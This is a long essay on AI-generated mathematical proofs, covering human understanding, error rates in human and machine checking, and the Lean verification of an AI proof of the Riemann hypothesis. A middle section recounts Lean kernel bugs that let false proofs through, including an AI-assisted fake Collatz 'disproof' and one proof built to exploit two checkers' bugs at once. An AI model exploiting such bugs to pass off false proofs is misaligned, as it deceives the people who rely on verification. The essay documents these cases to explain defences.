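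Tao's practical rule is that authors should not publish a result unless they can show that they could give a clear, expert-level talk about it. He adds that a proof no human can properly explain "should be viewed as incomplete", even if a proof assistant has verified it. This holds if "incomplete" refers to the five stages, since such a proof has passed only two of them, though anyone who follows Arkoudas and Bringsjord will rightly object that a formal proof has no missing steps.

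The rule is also easier to satisfy than Thurston's ideal. Appel, Haken and Lam could give expert talks about results they could not fully explain. The rule would have held back the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs as they first appeared, but not the older computer-assisted ones.

Tao considers the fifth stage the most valuable, and observes that AI systems depend on it, since they learn from theories that people spent centuries tidying up. Gamburd reports that the number theorist Peter Sarnak proposed a test of this dependence. A machine would get only the Ramanujan conjecture as Ramanujan stated it, with no outside data or theory, and would have to decide whether it is true. Sarnak expects the machine to fail, because known proofs of such theorems rely on theories that people developed to understand the subject. If he is wrong, he writes, "we will have to rethink what mathematics is". OpenAI's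 agents did not face this test, since they could search the literature and started from a human programme. Their success shows that digested mathematics has been useful to machines so far, but not that future systems will need people to digest it.

### Gamburd and the Enlightenment

Gamburd sees more at stake than the health of one profession. He begins with Horace Lamb, who wrote a standard textbook on fluids and said in 1932 that when he got to heaven he hoped for enlightenment about quantum electrodynamics and turbulence. "Enlightenment" can mean the eighteenth-century movement that wanted reason to replace authority, or the moment when a person sees why something is so. Gamburd argues that mathematics connected the two, because anyone with enough patience could check a proof in Euclid without taking Euclid's word for it. Mathematics was therefore evidence that people could have knowledge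 without authorities.

Gamburd writes that for about three centuries, publishing a theorem announced the result, identified who had found it and showed that somebody understood it. Nobody needed to separate these functions while proving a deep theorem required understanding it. He distinguishes a demonstration (from the Latin for "to show"), which requires an audience, from a certificate, which can make a result certain without one. He quotes the Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin, who contrasted climbing Everest with being dropped on the summit from the air.

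Gamburd calls a statement "revealed" if it is certifiably true but the people who hold it cannot comprehend it and rely on the authority of whatever certified it. His model is the medieval article of faith, which reached ordinary believers through a clergy and in a language they could not read. He thinks the turning point comes when mathematicians accept a revealed statement because a journal prints it, a prize rewards it or a field builds on it. Mathematicians may have begun building on one in November, through every result that had assumed the Riemann hypothesis.

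Mathematicians have always relied on results they have not checked. Gamburd compares this trust to accepting a promissory note, which any trained person could in principle redeem by reading the proof. If nobody can read the proof, nobody can redeem the note, so trusting such a proof is different from trusting one that a mathematician simply has not checked.

The religious comparison is less convincing. Gamburd says the authority is the Lean proof checker together with the corporation that owns the prover. But nobody had to trust Anthropic, because independent groups checked the Riemann proof with their own programs within days, and McBurnett did the same at home for the October proofs. A medieval layman had no such way to check a revelation. Mathematicians also understand what the Riemann hypothesis says. They don't know why it is true, which is a serious loss, but a smaller one than Gamburd's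 definition suggests.

### Objections from other mathematicians

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist, did not sign the declaration, but he begins *Why I didn’t sign the Fields medallists’ letter* (2026) by agreeing that people learn from working on a problem whether or not they solve it. When he was about eleven, he tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and started by looking at the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 differ by 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those numbers differ by 12, 18 and 24, which differ by 6 each time. Gowers found that repeatedly taking differences eventually gives a constant for any power. This did not prove Fermat's theorem, but it made his later lessons on polynomials much easier to understand.

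Gowers objects to calling understanding the primary goal. Some mathematicians mainly want to solve problems and see conceptual understanding as a very important means to that end, while others work on problems mainly in order to understand. Most fall somewhere in between. Gowers described this range a quarter of a century earlier in "The Two Cultures of Mathematics", and he thinks the variety has been good for the subject. The declaration could be read as implying that a large share of mathematicians, Gowers included, have the wrong temperament.

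He did not want to lead an opposing camp. He agrees that mathematics faces a crisis, and he feared that mathematicians would become bitterly divided. He also disclosed that OpenAI has given him free access to its models but has never paid him, and that he runs a group in Cambridge that tried to make computers prove theorems by studying how people do it. Language models have removed one of the main reasons for that work.

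Gowers is right that the declaration oversimplifies mathematicians, but his own account doesn't make an unreadable proof satisfying. A machine's proof gives the answer to somebody who wants to know it, but takes the problem away from somebody who wants to be the one to solve it. For mathematicians at that end of the range, a better explanation of the proof would not undo the harm, because the problem would still be solved.

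M. Levent Doğan, a postdoc in Munich, criticised the declaration on different grounds in the response that Proofs and Prompts printed beside Nguyen's. He completely agrees that mathematics is about understanding. But he thinks it is obvious that AI companies and mathematicians have different goals, and that saying so looks naive after leading mathematicians had spent years encouraging colleagues to work with AI. His main complaint is about the profession, in which departments count papers and citations, committees judge postdocs by their publication lists, and journals compete for results. He finds it strange to build institutions that reward output for decades and then blame machines for being extremely good at producing it. He thinks twenty-five Fields medallists could have pushed to change these rewards and wasted the chance.

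In *Align AI and Mathematics—to Something Else* (2026), the computational biologist Lior Pachter agrees with the signatories about the companies but thinks the same charge applies to mathematicians. The declaration calls students and ideas the profession's most precious resources, and Pachter answers that the profession has not nurtured either with care. He also notes that the signatories rushed out their own statement, which criticised rushed announcements.

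Neither criticism counts against the claim that understanding is the proper aim of mathematics, because a profession can have the right aim and reward the wrong things. Thurston had already said that the emphasis on credit for theorems did harm, and Tao wants less prestige for being first to a proof and more for refereeing and explaining. But Doğan and Pachter do weaken the claim that mathematicians have pursued this aim all along.

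### A description or a recommendation

Thurston's essay describes mathematicians as producing human understanding, but it also advises them to value a wider range of work than proving theorems. They would need that advice only if many of them behaved as though theorems were the product. Thurston also defines mathematicians as "those humans who advance human understanding of mathematics". By that definition, a machine's proof cannot count as progress until a person understands it, but the definition is not evidence of what mathematicians want.

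Writers often quote the essay as if it settled the matter. Hanna and Larvor (2020), in *As Thurston Says?*, compared it with the testimony of equally distinguished mathematicians who use digital tools, and found that they describe mathematical practice very differently. They point out that Thurston had warned against assuming a "uniform, objective and firmly established theory and practice of mathematical proof". Thurston was also not neutral, though that doesn't make him wrong. As *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) observes, readers tend to forget that he was defending his own work against Jaffe and Quinn.

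Mathematicians' past behaviour is only a weak test of this view. If Tao is right that solving and understanding used to advance together, mathematicians seldom had to choose between them, so we can't tell from most of their history which they cared about more. The four-colour theorem is one of the few cases in which they got a solution without much understanding. They accepted and used the theorem, but some kept working on better proofs for fifty years.

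As a recommendation, the view rests on several reasons, some of which better machines could weaken. Rav argues that proofs carry methods, but this would matter less if machines could reuse one another's methods without people. Cohn argues that people need understanding to ask good questions, but machines might learn to do that too. The remaining reason is that understanding is worth having in itself, which no improvement in machines can weaken. Thurston put it this way in 2010, in a passage that *W. P. Thurston and French mathematics* (2019) reproduces: "Mathematics only exists in a living community of mathematicians that spreads understanding". If he is right, mathematics could stop while the list of proved theorems kept growing. That gives people a reason to keep learning why theorems are true, but not a reason to reject a theorem that a machine has proved.

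## Whether machine checking is more reliable than human reading

Even if the aims of mathematics give no reason to reject a theorem that a machine has proved, doubts about reliability could. Deligne said that he believed a proof if he understood it, which treats a person's own reading as the safest check. David Hume questioned how safe that is in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). He held that the rules of demonstration are certain, but that people apply them with faculties that sometimes fail, so a demonstration only ever gives them a high probability. He observed that a mathematician's confidence in a new proof grows with each rereading, grows more when friends approve, and is highest when the learned world agrees. He compared this to the way merchants keep long accounts, arranging the books so that mistakes will show rather than relying on one clerk's arithmetic.

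### What a second checker adds

Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps, and its author has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting each step wrong, independently of the others. The chance of at least one error is then 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 9.5 percent. For a proof of 10,000 steps, it is about 63 percent.

Suppose someone else reads the 1,000 steps and would overlook an error one time in ten. The chance that the proof contains an error and the reader misses it is just under 1 percent. A second reader who is equally good and fully independent brings this below one in a thousand.

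Readers are seldom fully independent, because the same plausible mistake can fool all of them. Suppose each reader misses 10 percent of errors, including 5 percent that fool everybody, and that readers miss the others independently. Two readers then both miss an error about 5.3 percent of the time, instead of the 1 percent expected if they were fully independent. A hundred more readers would hardly lower that figure, because 5 percent of errors fool everybody.

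Hume drew the more radical conclusion that repeated doubts about our own reliability must finally reduce confidence to nothing. A person who estimates their own reliability may get the estimate wrong, may also misjudge how good the estimate is, and so on. Hume's conclusion does not follow, because the doubts may shrink quickly enough. If they are one tenth, one hundredth, one thousandth and so on, the remaining confidence is 0.9 × 0.99 × 0.999 × …, which never falls below 0.89.

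The calculation is also based on the assumption that any error invalidates a proof. That is true of a formal proof, but errors in a human proof can often be corrected without changing the main argument, as were the 800 small errors that Laurel Appel found in Appel and Haken's proof. A published proof is therefore much more likely to contain an error than its theorem is to be false.

### Errors that people missed

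Kempe's error went unnoticed for eleven years, and others lasted longer. Josip Plemelj published a solution to Hilbert's twenty-first problem in 1908, and Andrei Bolibrukh found a counterexample in 1989. Max Dehn published a proof of a basic lemma about three-dimensional spaces in 1910. Hellmuth Kneser found a gap in the proof in 1929, and nobody proved the lemma until 1956.

Two people can even publish proofs of the same false theorem. In 1933 Wilhelm Grunwald published a result which implies that a whole number is an exact nth power if, for all but finitely many primes p, it leaves the same remainder on division by p as some nth power. George Whaples later gave a different proof. In 1948 Shianghao Wang pointed out that 16 leaves the same remainder as some eighth power on division by any odd prime, but is not itself the eighth power of a whole number. For example, 16 and 3⁸ = 6,561 both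 leave remainder 2 on division by 7. Someone who took Whaples's proof as independent confirmation of Grunwald's would have become more confident in a false theorem.

The Fields medallist Vladimir Voevodsky explained in a 2014 essay how such errors survive, using two of his own. Around 1990 he and Mikhail Kapranov published a theorem, and in 1998 Carlos Simpson announced a counterexample. Simpson could not say where their proof went wrong, so it was unclear who had made the mistake, and Voevodsky went on believing the theorem until 2013. The other error was in a key lemma of a paper from the early 1990s. Several groups studied the paper in seminars and used it in their work without noticing the error. Voevodsky found it while lecturing on the paper, and replaced the lemma with a weaker one that was good enough. He concluded that a technical argument by a trusted author, if it resembles arguments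 known to be correct, "is hardly ever checked in detail". Readers who trust the author therefore all miss the same errors. Voevodsky began to write his own proofs in Coq.

Peter Scholze, another Fields medallist, asked Lean users in 2020 to formalize a theorem he had proved with Dustin Clausen. He suspected that nobody else had worked through the details, and he recalled that top mathematicians had once accepted a proof of his that contained a fatal mistake. According to a 2026 talk by Lean's developers, Scholze still had "small lingering doubts" about the new proof. A team led by Johan Commelin verified the proof with only minor corrections, without fully understanding it.

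These stories don't provide an error rate, because they cover only errors that somebody caught. Matthew Inglis and colleagues measured something narrower in an experiment published in 2013, asking 109 research mathematicians whether a short argument from undergraduate calculus was a valid proof. The argument starts from the fact that (xᵏ⁺¹ − 1)/(k + 1) is an integral of xᵏ for every power k other than −1. This function approaches ln x as k approaches −1, and the conclusion is that ln x is an integral of 1/x.

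The conclusion is true, but the argument assumes without comment that the limit of the integrals is the integral of the limit, which fails for some other families of functions. About 27 percent of the mathematicians called the proof valid, and the rest called it invalid. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Most of those who had accepted it still called it valid after the researchers showed them the objection.

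The quarter of the mathematicians who accepted the proof had not been fooled into a false belief, because the missing step can be supplied. They disagreed with the rest about what an author may leave out, so a referee's verdict still depends partly on who the referee is. A proof assistant would stop every user at the missing step.

### Faults in machines and in checkers

Computers also make mistakes. In 1994 the number theorist Thomas Nicely found that Intel's Pentium chip divided some numbers incorrectly. It gave 4,195,835 ÷ 3,145,727 as 1.33374 instead of 1.33382. Yu and Jia (2025), in *Truth Without Comprehension*, mention this flaw and a bug in Coq's kernel that briefly let false theorems through in the early 2010s. They also cite the computer scientist Ken Thompson, who showed that a corrupted compiler can sabotage a program whose code is correct. They argue that every proof checker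 depends on other programs and on hardware that nobody can fully examine, so trust in a checker never has a secure foundation.

This resembles Hume's regress. Here too the total doubt can remain small, because accidental faults tend to differ from one machine to another and comparing their results exposes them. Thomas Nicely discovered the Pentium's flaw when a new computer disagreed with his older ones.

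A bug in a proof checker's kernel gives the same wrong answer on every machine, so rechecking the proof on another machine won't reveal it. In 2020 Matthieu Sozeau and colleagues reported that people had found about one critical bug a year in Coq. Such a bug usually affects only unusual definitions, so a proof is unlikely to run into it by chance.

The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found with the help of OpenAI's model GPT‑5.6 Sol and that the developers fixed on 22 July 2026. A Lean file can contain small programs that run while Lean processes it, and a malicious program could use the bug to make the kernel accept a proof of a contradiction, from which any theorem follows. Such programs could already get false results accepted in simpler ways, so the developers recommended checking suspicious proofs separately, and proofs that exploited this bug did not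 pass that check.

According to an account by Leonardo de Moura, Lean's creator, excerpted in skybrian's *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture on 25 July. The conjecture says that if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing each odd number n by 3n + 1, every starting number eventually leads to 1. Lean accepted the invalid disproof because its kernel failed to check one part of nested inductive types, which are definitions such as "a tree consists of a list of smaller trees". On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it, and the developers had a fix within an hour.

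The separate checker nanoda did not have this bug, so running it alongside Lean's kernel should have caught the false proof. But according to the notes for the Lean release that fixed the bug, Kumar showed that one proof could exploit both this bug and an unrelated one in nanoda. Multiplying the error rates of independent checkers makes sense only if errors occur by accident. Someone looking for weaknesses can combine them, and AI systems are now good at finding them.

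Nobody seems to have caught an AI system doing this on its own initiative. Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has seen it only from agents that people had asked to do it. In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, an online post about a wager, one side predicts that within a year a false Lean proof will survive scrutiny by both people and AI systems, but notes that anyone who reviewed the Collatz disproof, including Claude, could see that it was a cheat. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports that in September Lean displayed its marks of approval beside a "proof" of the theorem only a few lines long. That fault lay outside the kernel, in a function that cuts up text.

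People responded to the bugs by simplifying Lean's logic and writing more checkers, and a public comparison now includes 36. But Breitner thought the real solution was a verified checker, a program that comes with a formal proof that it never accepts a proof of a false statement. On 30 July he began with something more modest, working with Claude to modify nanoda so that it justified each step in set theory as it ran. Whenever it replaced one expression with another, it had to prove that both stood for the same set. This worked for much of Mathlib but was too slow. He then wrote con-leche, a verified checker, which he had only just finished when Alpöge released his proof.

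Because of Gödel's result on consistency, a proof that a checker is sound has to assume something. The proof for con-leche assumes set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. This assumption is natural because of a result that Thomas Hales, who led the Flyspeck project, explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026). Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to translate set theory into a logic like Lean's, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in such a logic would therefore be a problem well beyond Lean.

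### Checking the Riemann proof

In Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), Kevin Buzzard gave four questions to ask about any Lean proof written by an AI system. He asked whether the formal statement matches the theorem people mean, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement, and whether the proof avoids tricks that exploit a bug. He published these questions on 12 November, eight days before the Riemann proof appeared, and the Lean and Mathlib communities used the same four tests when they certified that proof on 21 November.

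The first test, the Riemann hypothesis, was the easiest because its statement was already in Mathlib and experts in Lean and number theory had examined it. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor −2(n + 1) for any natural number n, then the real part of s is 1/2. Natural numbers start at 0 in Lean, so −2(n + 1) correctly gives −2, −4, −6 and so on. The exception for 1 is there because the sum that defines the zeta function is infinite at 1. Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one there, and the exception keeps that artificial value from affecting the hypothesis.

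Compiling the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis took hours. A public table kept by Andrew Sutherland of MIT, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026), shows that all 175,187 files compiled without errors on the afternoon of the announcement. Dozens of people repeated this and obtained identical copies of the exported proof, the finished proof written out as plain data. Compiling is not always so easy. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory, and the company had to give him access to a machine with 96 cores.

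To check that the code proved the right statement, the community wrote the statement in a separate file that imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools, comparator and a mode of con-leche, then confirmed that Alpöge's library proved exactly that statement. This step matters because a long proof could change a definition, unnoticed, so that the theorem becomes trivial. According to Number 10's *Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), critics complained that some of the library's intermediate definitions had no real content. Such definitions may confuse a reader, but they cannot weaken the conclusion, which uses only Mathlib's definitions.

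Several programs then checked the proof itself:

- Lean's official kernel accepted every one of the 175,187 files.
- nanoda, which is written in the programming language Rust, accepted the exported proof after about 28 minutes on 80 threads.
- lean4lean, by Mario Carneiro, reached its step limit on five files and accepted them once Sutherland raised the limit.
- con-leche accepted the exported proof in just over three minutes on 64 threads. An older version had declined to judge it because it did not support one of the types in the proof.
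- con-ron, the other formally verified checker, also accepted the proof.

The exported proof contains no programs that could run and interfere with its checkers. The bug that Trail of Bits found in Lean's text functions affected the version used to compile the Riemann proof, but it cannot affect a separate checker written in Rust. Hardware errors are an even smaller worry. Lam estimated one undetected error per thousand hours, and the nanoda run used about 37 hours of processor time, which would give roughly a 4 percent chance of any error. An error would matter only if it made the program accept an invalid step, and the same thing would then have to happen in the other runs.

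The checkers also listed the proof's axioms, because an author can add an axiom in a single line. Adding the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom, for example, would make it trivial to prove. Alpöge's theorems depend only on Lean's three standard axioms, which mathematicians use without mentioning them. Propext makes two statements equal if each implies the other. Classical.choice lets one pick an element from anything that is not empty. Quot.sound makes related objects equal once they have been grouped together, as when 1/2 and 2/4 become the same number.

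Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's servers and published his scripts (Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). He and Sutherland both ran their checks with Claude Code, a tool made by the company whose model found the proof. Nobody has to trust the tool's report, which would be a serious shared fault, because they published the files and commands, and anyone with about 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the run without Claude Code.

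Sutherland put the chance of anything being wrong at approximately zero. That seems right for the claim that the code proves Mathlib's statement. The July bugs make it sensible to use several checkers, including a verified one, but the Riemann proof has passed that test. No journal's referees could give comparable assurance about a long proof. The twelve who examined Hales's proof were only 99 percent certain of it, and the classification of finite simple groups had a gap for about twenty years after Gorenstein announced that it was complete. If people insist on human reading because they think it makes errors less likely, they are mistaken, at least about the steps of a proof.

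### What a person still has to read

No checker can tell whether a formal statement expresses what people meant. Lecture notes from MIT (2026) call this "specification risk" and leave it to the human user. Buzzard illustrates it with two lines of Lean that seem to state Fermat's Last Theorem. The code states that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are natural numbers and n is at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Lean still compiles it because it is well formed, though Lean would reject any proof of it.

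A person who knows Lean can spot that slip in seconds, but other statements take far more work to check. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines of definitions that are not yet in Mathlib. The company Axiom has announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, including those of all the sporadic groups, most of which are not yet in Mathlib. Buzzard has met nobody who claims to have checked those definitions carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that they are correct is that Axiom's system proved the theorem. This is reasonable, because an incorrect list of groups would probably make the theorem false, and then no proof would exist. It is also the reverse of normal practice, in which people trust a proof because they understand the statement.

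OpenAI's October results show what can go wrong when nobody compares the theorem in the code with the theorem in the paper. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 have code that does not state the paper's main theorem, according to Xena. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the fifth section. OpenAI never said that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who sees "checked in Lean" beside the title could easily assume so. That assumption is risky because unchecked proofs can be wrong. OpenAI has already withdrawn three of the papers that had no Lean code because of a sign error.

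A formal proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. Torres describes an October 2026 paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof released with OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the 166-page written proof. The theorem is still proved, but readers of the written argument cannot assume that Lean has checked it. This problem did not arise with the Riemann proof because Alpöge published no written version.

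### A readable proof that nobody has confirmed

Alessandro Masullo's proof of the Riemann hypothesis, made public on the same day as Alpöge's, had been checked in the traditional way. In *Hurried Announcement* (2026), Ravi Vakil wrote that the Stanford number theorist Brian Conrad had studied the draft closely for months, that Masullo was working through Conrad's extensive comments, and that it was "so far looking good". The plan had been to bring Masullo to Stanford for a year to polish the text and let more people read it before any announcement. Vakil released it early and asked readers to check it, formalize it and fill any small gaps.

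If one step in 10,000 is wrong on average, and a page has perhaps thirty steps, a 940-page proof has about a 94 percent chance of containing at least one error. So we learn little from the problems that readers using AI models reported within hours unless somebody shows that one of them cannot be repaired. In *Initial Thoughts on RH*, the number theorist Frank Calegari, who blogs as Persiflage (2026), did not take the AI reports at face value, because ChatGPT often raises grave objections to mistakes that are easy to fix. He was sceptical of the proof because of what he had heard about Masullo's earlier claims, but he had never met Masullo and allowed that he could be wrong. He also thought that Vakil should not have posted the draft, since Vakil is president of the American Mathematical Society and the post looked like an endorsement.

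By 23 November Conrad was describing the manuscript as "undergoing major revision", according to Number 10. Reports from the end of the month still treat it as unconfirmed. Conrad's months of work have not settled whether the method succeeds, while the checkers needed about a day for a far longer proof. They could not have checked Masullo's draft that quickly, because somebody would first have to translate its 940 pages into Lean. If the method works, that translation would give the Riemann hypothesis a proof that people wrote to be read and that a machine has checked, which it still lacks.

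## What it is to understand a proof, and whether machines can supply it

Several programs have confirmed the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so people who are still dissatisfied with it want something other than certainty. Like Thurston and Rav, they usually say they want understanding. But philosophers disagree about what it takes to understand a proof, and a short proof is the easiest way to see why.

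### Two proofs about the square root of 2

No fraction has a square of exactly 2. The best-known proof starts from the assumption that some fraction a/b does, and that it is in lowest terms, so a and b have no common factor. Then a² = 2b², so a² is even. Odd numbers have odd squares, so a is even too, and we can write it as 2c. This gives 4c² = 2b², or b² = 2c², so b is also even. Then a and b share the factor 2, which contradicts the assumption that a/b is in lowest terms.

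Another proof works by counting prime factors. Every whole number above 1 is a product of primes in only one way. Squaring a number doubles the number of times each prime occurs in it, so 2 occurs an even number of times in a² and in b². It then occurs an odd number of times in 2b², so a² and 2b² cannot be equal.

In 1978 the philosopher Mark Steiner argued that a proof explains its theorem if it depends on a property that distinguishes the object in the theorem from others of its kind, and if putting a different object into the proof shows how the theorem changes. The factor-counting proof meets this test. If 4 replaces 2, the right-hand side gains two factors of 2, so the count stays even and there is no contradiction, because 4 has the square root 2. If 8 replaces 2, the right-hand side gains three factors, so the count is odd and the contradiction returns. The proof works for exactly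 those whole numbers in which some prime factor occurs an odd number of times, which are the ones that are not perfect squares.

The even-and-odd proof does much worse. To adapt it to 3, one has to check separately that a² is a multiple of 3 only if a is. The corresponding claim about 8 is false, since 4² is a multiple of 8 and 4 is not. The proof therefore fails for 8, even though the square root of 8 is not a fraction either. Its readers learn that the theorem is true of 2, but not which feature of 2 makes it true.

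The four-colour proof meets Steiner's test only in part. On a flat map, Euler's formula makes the total charge 12. On the surface of a ring doughnut, V − E + F is 0 instead of 2, so the total charge is 0 and every vertex can have degree six. One such network has seven vertices, each joined to the other six, and needs seven colours. A reader can see from this how the theorem depends on the surface, but the proof gives no similar explanation of why each configuration on the list is reducible.

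Michael Resnik and David Kushner objected to Steiner in 1987 that a proof explains something only relative to a question someone asks. A beginner who has never heard of prime factorization may get more from the even-and-odd proof. The factor-counting proof also relies on the uniqueness of factorization, which needs its own proof, so a reader who takes uniqueness on trust still has something left unexplained. Still, even this reader can see from the factor-counting proof that the square root of 8 is irrational too.

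### Abilities and plans

Steiner's test applies to proofs, regardless of how readers understand them. In *Mathematical Understanding*, Avigad (2026) argues that a theory of understanding should instead describe people's abilities to think and reason mathematically. In 2008, he listed some of the abilities involved in understanding a proof, including filling in a step when challenged, outlining the argument, separating the key idea from the routine parts, saying where the proof uses each assumption, and generalising the result.

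On this account, a student who has memorised the factor-counting proof but can't say what happens to it when 4 replaces 2 doesn't understand it, even if the proof is explanatory. A student who notices that the even-and-odd proof also works for 3, 5, 6 and 7 but fails for 8, and starts looking for the reason, understands that less explanatory proof rather well. Understanding in this sense comes in degrees, and other people can test it.

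Hamami and Morris (2024), in *Understanding in mathematics*, propose that to understand a proof is to reconstruct the plan behind it. They draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's theory of planning, in which people adopt a goal and then settle on the steps to reach it. The even-and-odd proof assumes that the fraction is in lowest terms so that any common factor will produce a contradiction. The author then looks for a common factor, and shows that a is even in order to show that b is. A reader who sees what each step is for has reconstructed the plan. This is close to Poincaré's wish to know why the inferences link together in one order rather than another.

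Hamami and Morris can therefore say that someone fully understands the even-and-odd proof, while Steiner can say that this person still doesn't know why the theorem is true. Avigad could add that the person's understanding has a gap if they don't know what to do with the number 8. All three can be right, because understanding a proof is different from understanding why its theorem is true.

People who complain about the Riemann proof have both kinds of understanding in mind. Buzzard's remark that nobody knows why the theorem is true resembles Steiner's demand. Tao's rule that authors should be able to give an expert-level talk requires them to know the plan and to have some of the abilities Avigad describes, such as answering questions from the audience. An author could give such a talk without knowing why the theorem is true.

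Kempe's proof shows that people can be wrong about whether they understand something. For eleven years mathematicians grasped its plan well enough to outline it and name its key idea, and they would surely have said they understood the proof, but nobody could have defended the step that fails. Feeling that one understands a proof is therefore weak evidence that one does, and Avigad's insistence on abilities is useful because other people can check for them.

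### Proofs that many people understand in part

Nobody understands the whole proof of the classification of finite simple groups, but specialists understand its parts. This does not affect whether the proof is explanatory in Steiner's sense. The abilities Avigad describes can be divided among people, so the specialists can answer any challenge together. Plans are also easy to share, because one person can know what each part has to achieve and leave the details to others. But someone can know the plan without noticing that a part is missing. Gorenstein knew the plan as well as anyone when he announced that the proof was complete, and one part was missing.

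In his reply in Proofs and Prompts, Nguyen expects people to divide up machine-generated proofs in the same way, and writes that "it may take a village of mathematicians" to interpret one. He thinks this may be useful, because they would have to decide what is worth understanding. Moradifam (2026), in *What Remains Human in Mathematics in the Age of AI*, also expects mathematicians to use theorems whose full proofs are beyond any one person, and cites the classification and the four-colour theorem as partial precedents. But people can divide up a proof only if somebody understands each part, which was not true of the later steps of the Riemann proof in November 2026.

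### Whether mathematicians agree about which proofs explain

In a 2021 study, Juan Pablo Mejía-Ramos and colleagues asked 38 mathematicians to compare several proofs of the same statement by how well they explained it, and found extremely high agreement. This counts against treating the demand for explanation as a matter of taste. Some of the mathematicians' judgements contradicted what philosophers had written about which types of proof explain.

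In 2016, however, Matthew Inglis and Andrew Aberdein reported that mathematicians disagreed widely when asked to judge one proof for its beauty, intricacy, precision and usefulness. The two results are compatible, because the earlier study asked about different qualities, and it is probably easier to compare two proofs of one fact than to rate a single proof. So a demand for explanation refers to something real, at least for proofs that everyone in the later study could read. Research-level proofs are harder to test because few people can read any given one.

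### Whether a machine can understand a proof

If understanding a proof consists of abilities, the definition doesn't require whoever has them to be human. Some of the best evidence on whether machines have them comes from First Proof, a project in which mathematicians give AI systems research problems that they have solved but not published. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the second test. Four systems had 24 hours to work on ten problems without human help. Experts refereed the 39 solutions without knowing which system had written which. They passed 17, covering seven problems, asked for major revisions to three and rejected 19.

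One problem was almost a test of understanding. Richard Schwartz had proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip with its ends joined after a half twist, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. For First Proof he changed the question so that the maps no longer had to preserve lengths, as folded paper does. He wrote beforehand that an AI system would have to either find its own proof or recognise that his paper was relevant, understand its proofs and translate them to the new setting. Three systems translated his proofs. The fourth cited his theorem as if it applied directly, although the theorem assumes that the band doesn't stretch.

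By Avigad's standard, three of the systems had an ability associated with understanding, while the fourth did not identify where an assumption mattered. That judgment may be too generous to the three, since parts of one solution followed Schwartz's paper line by line, including its labels, without citing it. A student with limited understanding could do that if the new setting were close enough to the old one. A solution to another problem is harder to explain this way. It proved a stronger intermediate result than the human solution, by a different route, and all three referees rated it essentially flawless.

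The systems looked weaker at planning proofs. One solution in the theory of computability was correct in every technical detail, but a referee found that its summary of the proof strategy was "at best misleading and at worst simply a false description". On Hamami and Morris's account, this error counts against saying that the system understood its own proof.

On Thurston's view, however, the aim is for people to understand, so a machine's understanding would not be enough. Anyone who shares that view should care more about whether machines can explain proofs than whether they understand them.

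### Why machines might prove well and explain badly

Doğan, who also responded in Proofs and Prompts, asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving theorems but stay bad at explaining them. Explanation may still lag behind, because a system can use a kernel to check at once whether its proof is correct, but no program can reliably check whether a reader has understood it. Tao calls exposition a much "fuzzier" target for this reason.

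The second First Proof test gave no separate grades for exposition. Under its rules, a comprehensible and correct solution could get nothing worse than "minor revisions", however bad the writing was, so the referees' comments are more informative about exposition than their grades. The systems tended to work through routine steps meticulously, in one case explaining that (d − 1) − b equals d − b − 1, and hurry over the hardest ones, sometimes saying that the claim followed from "standard arguments". None of the solutions to two geometrical problems included a figure. All three referees found one system's solution to a problem about lattices complete and correct, but one of them said that it followed the human strategy "with the conceptual underpinnings stripped out".

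Some examples were better. Referees thought one system's account of the computability problem was perhaps slightly clearer than a typical human solution, apart from its missing citations. They praised another solution as close to what a mathematician would write.

The third test, in October, scored exposition separately. According to First Proof (2026), the best system solved nine of the ten problems, but a third of its solutions had negative average scores for exposition. Doğan can fairly reply that these systems were a few months old and that nothing suggests a permanent limit. But the result shows that being able to prove a theorem does not guarantee being able to explain it.

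Weinreich (2026), in *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, objects that First Proof took donations from the companies whose models it tested, and that some of this money went to the referees as research grants. The concern about appearances is fair, but the money is unlikely to have affected these findings much, since the referees did not know whose work they were reading and their comments on the writing were often harsh.

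Tao also worries about excessive polish, a different fault that better writing could make worse. When people write a proof, they usually leave traces of the parts they found difficult, such as an apology, an unusually careful lemma or a paragraph plainly rewritten several times. Readers can see from these traces where to slow down. AI systems remove them along with the typos, and the result can be "easy to read and hard to learn from". Tao reproduces a page from a 1991 paper by Jean Bourgain that he covered with frustrated notes when he was young. He learned how Bourgain thought by struggling through such papers, and he later sought them out.

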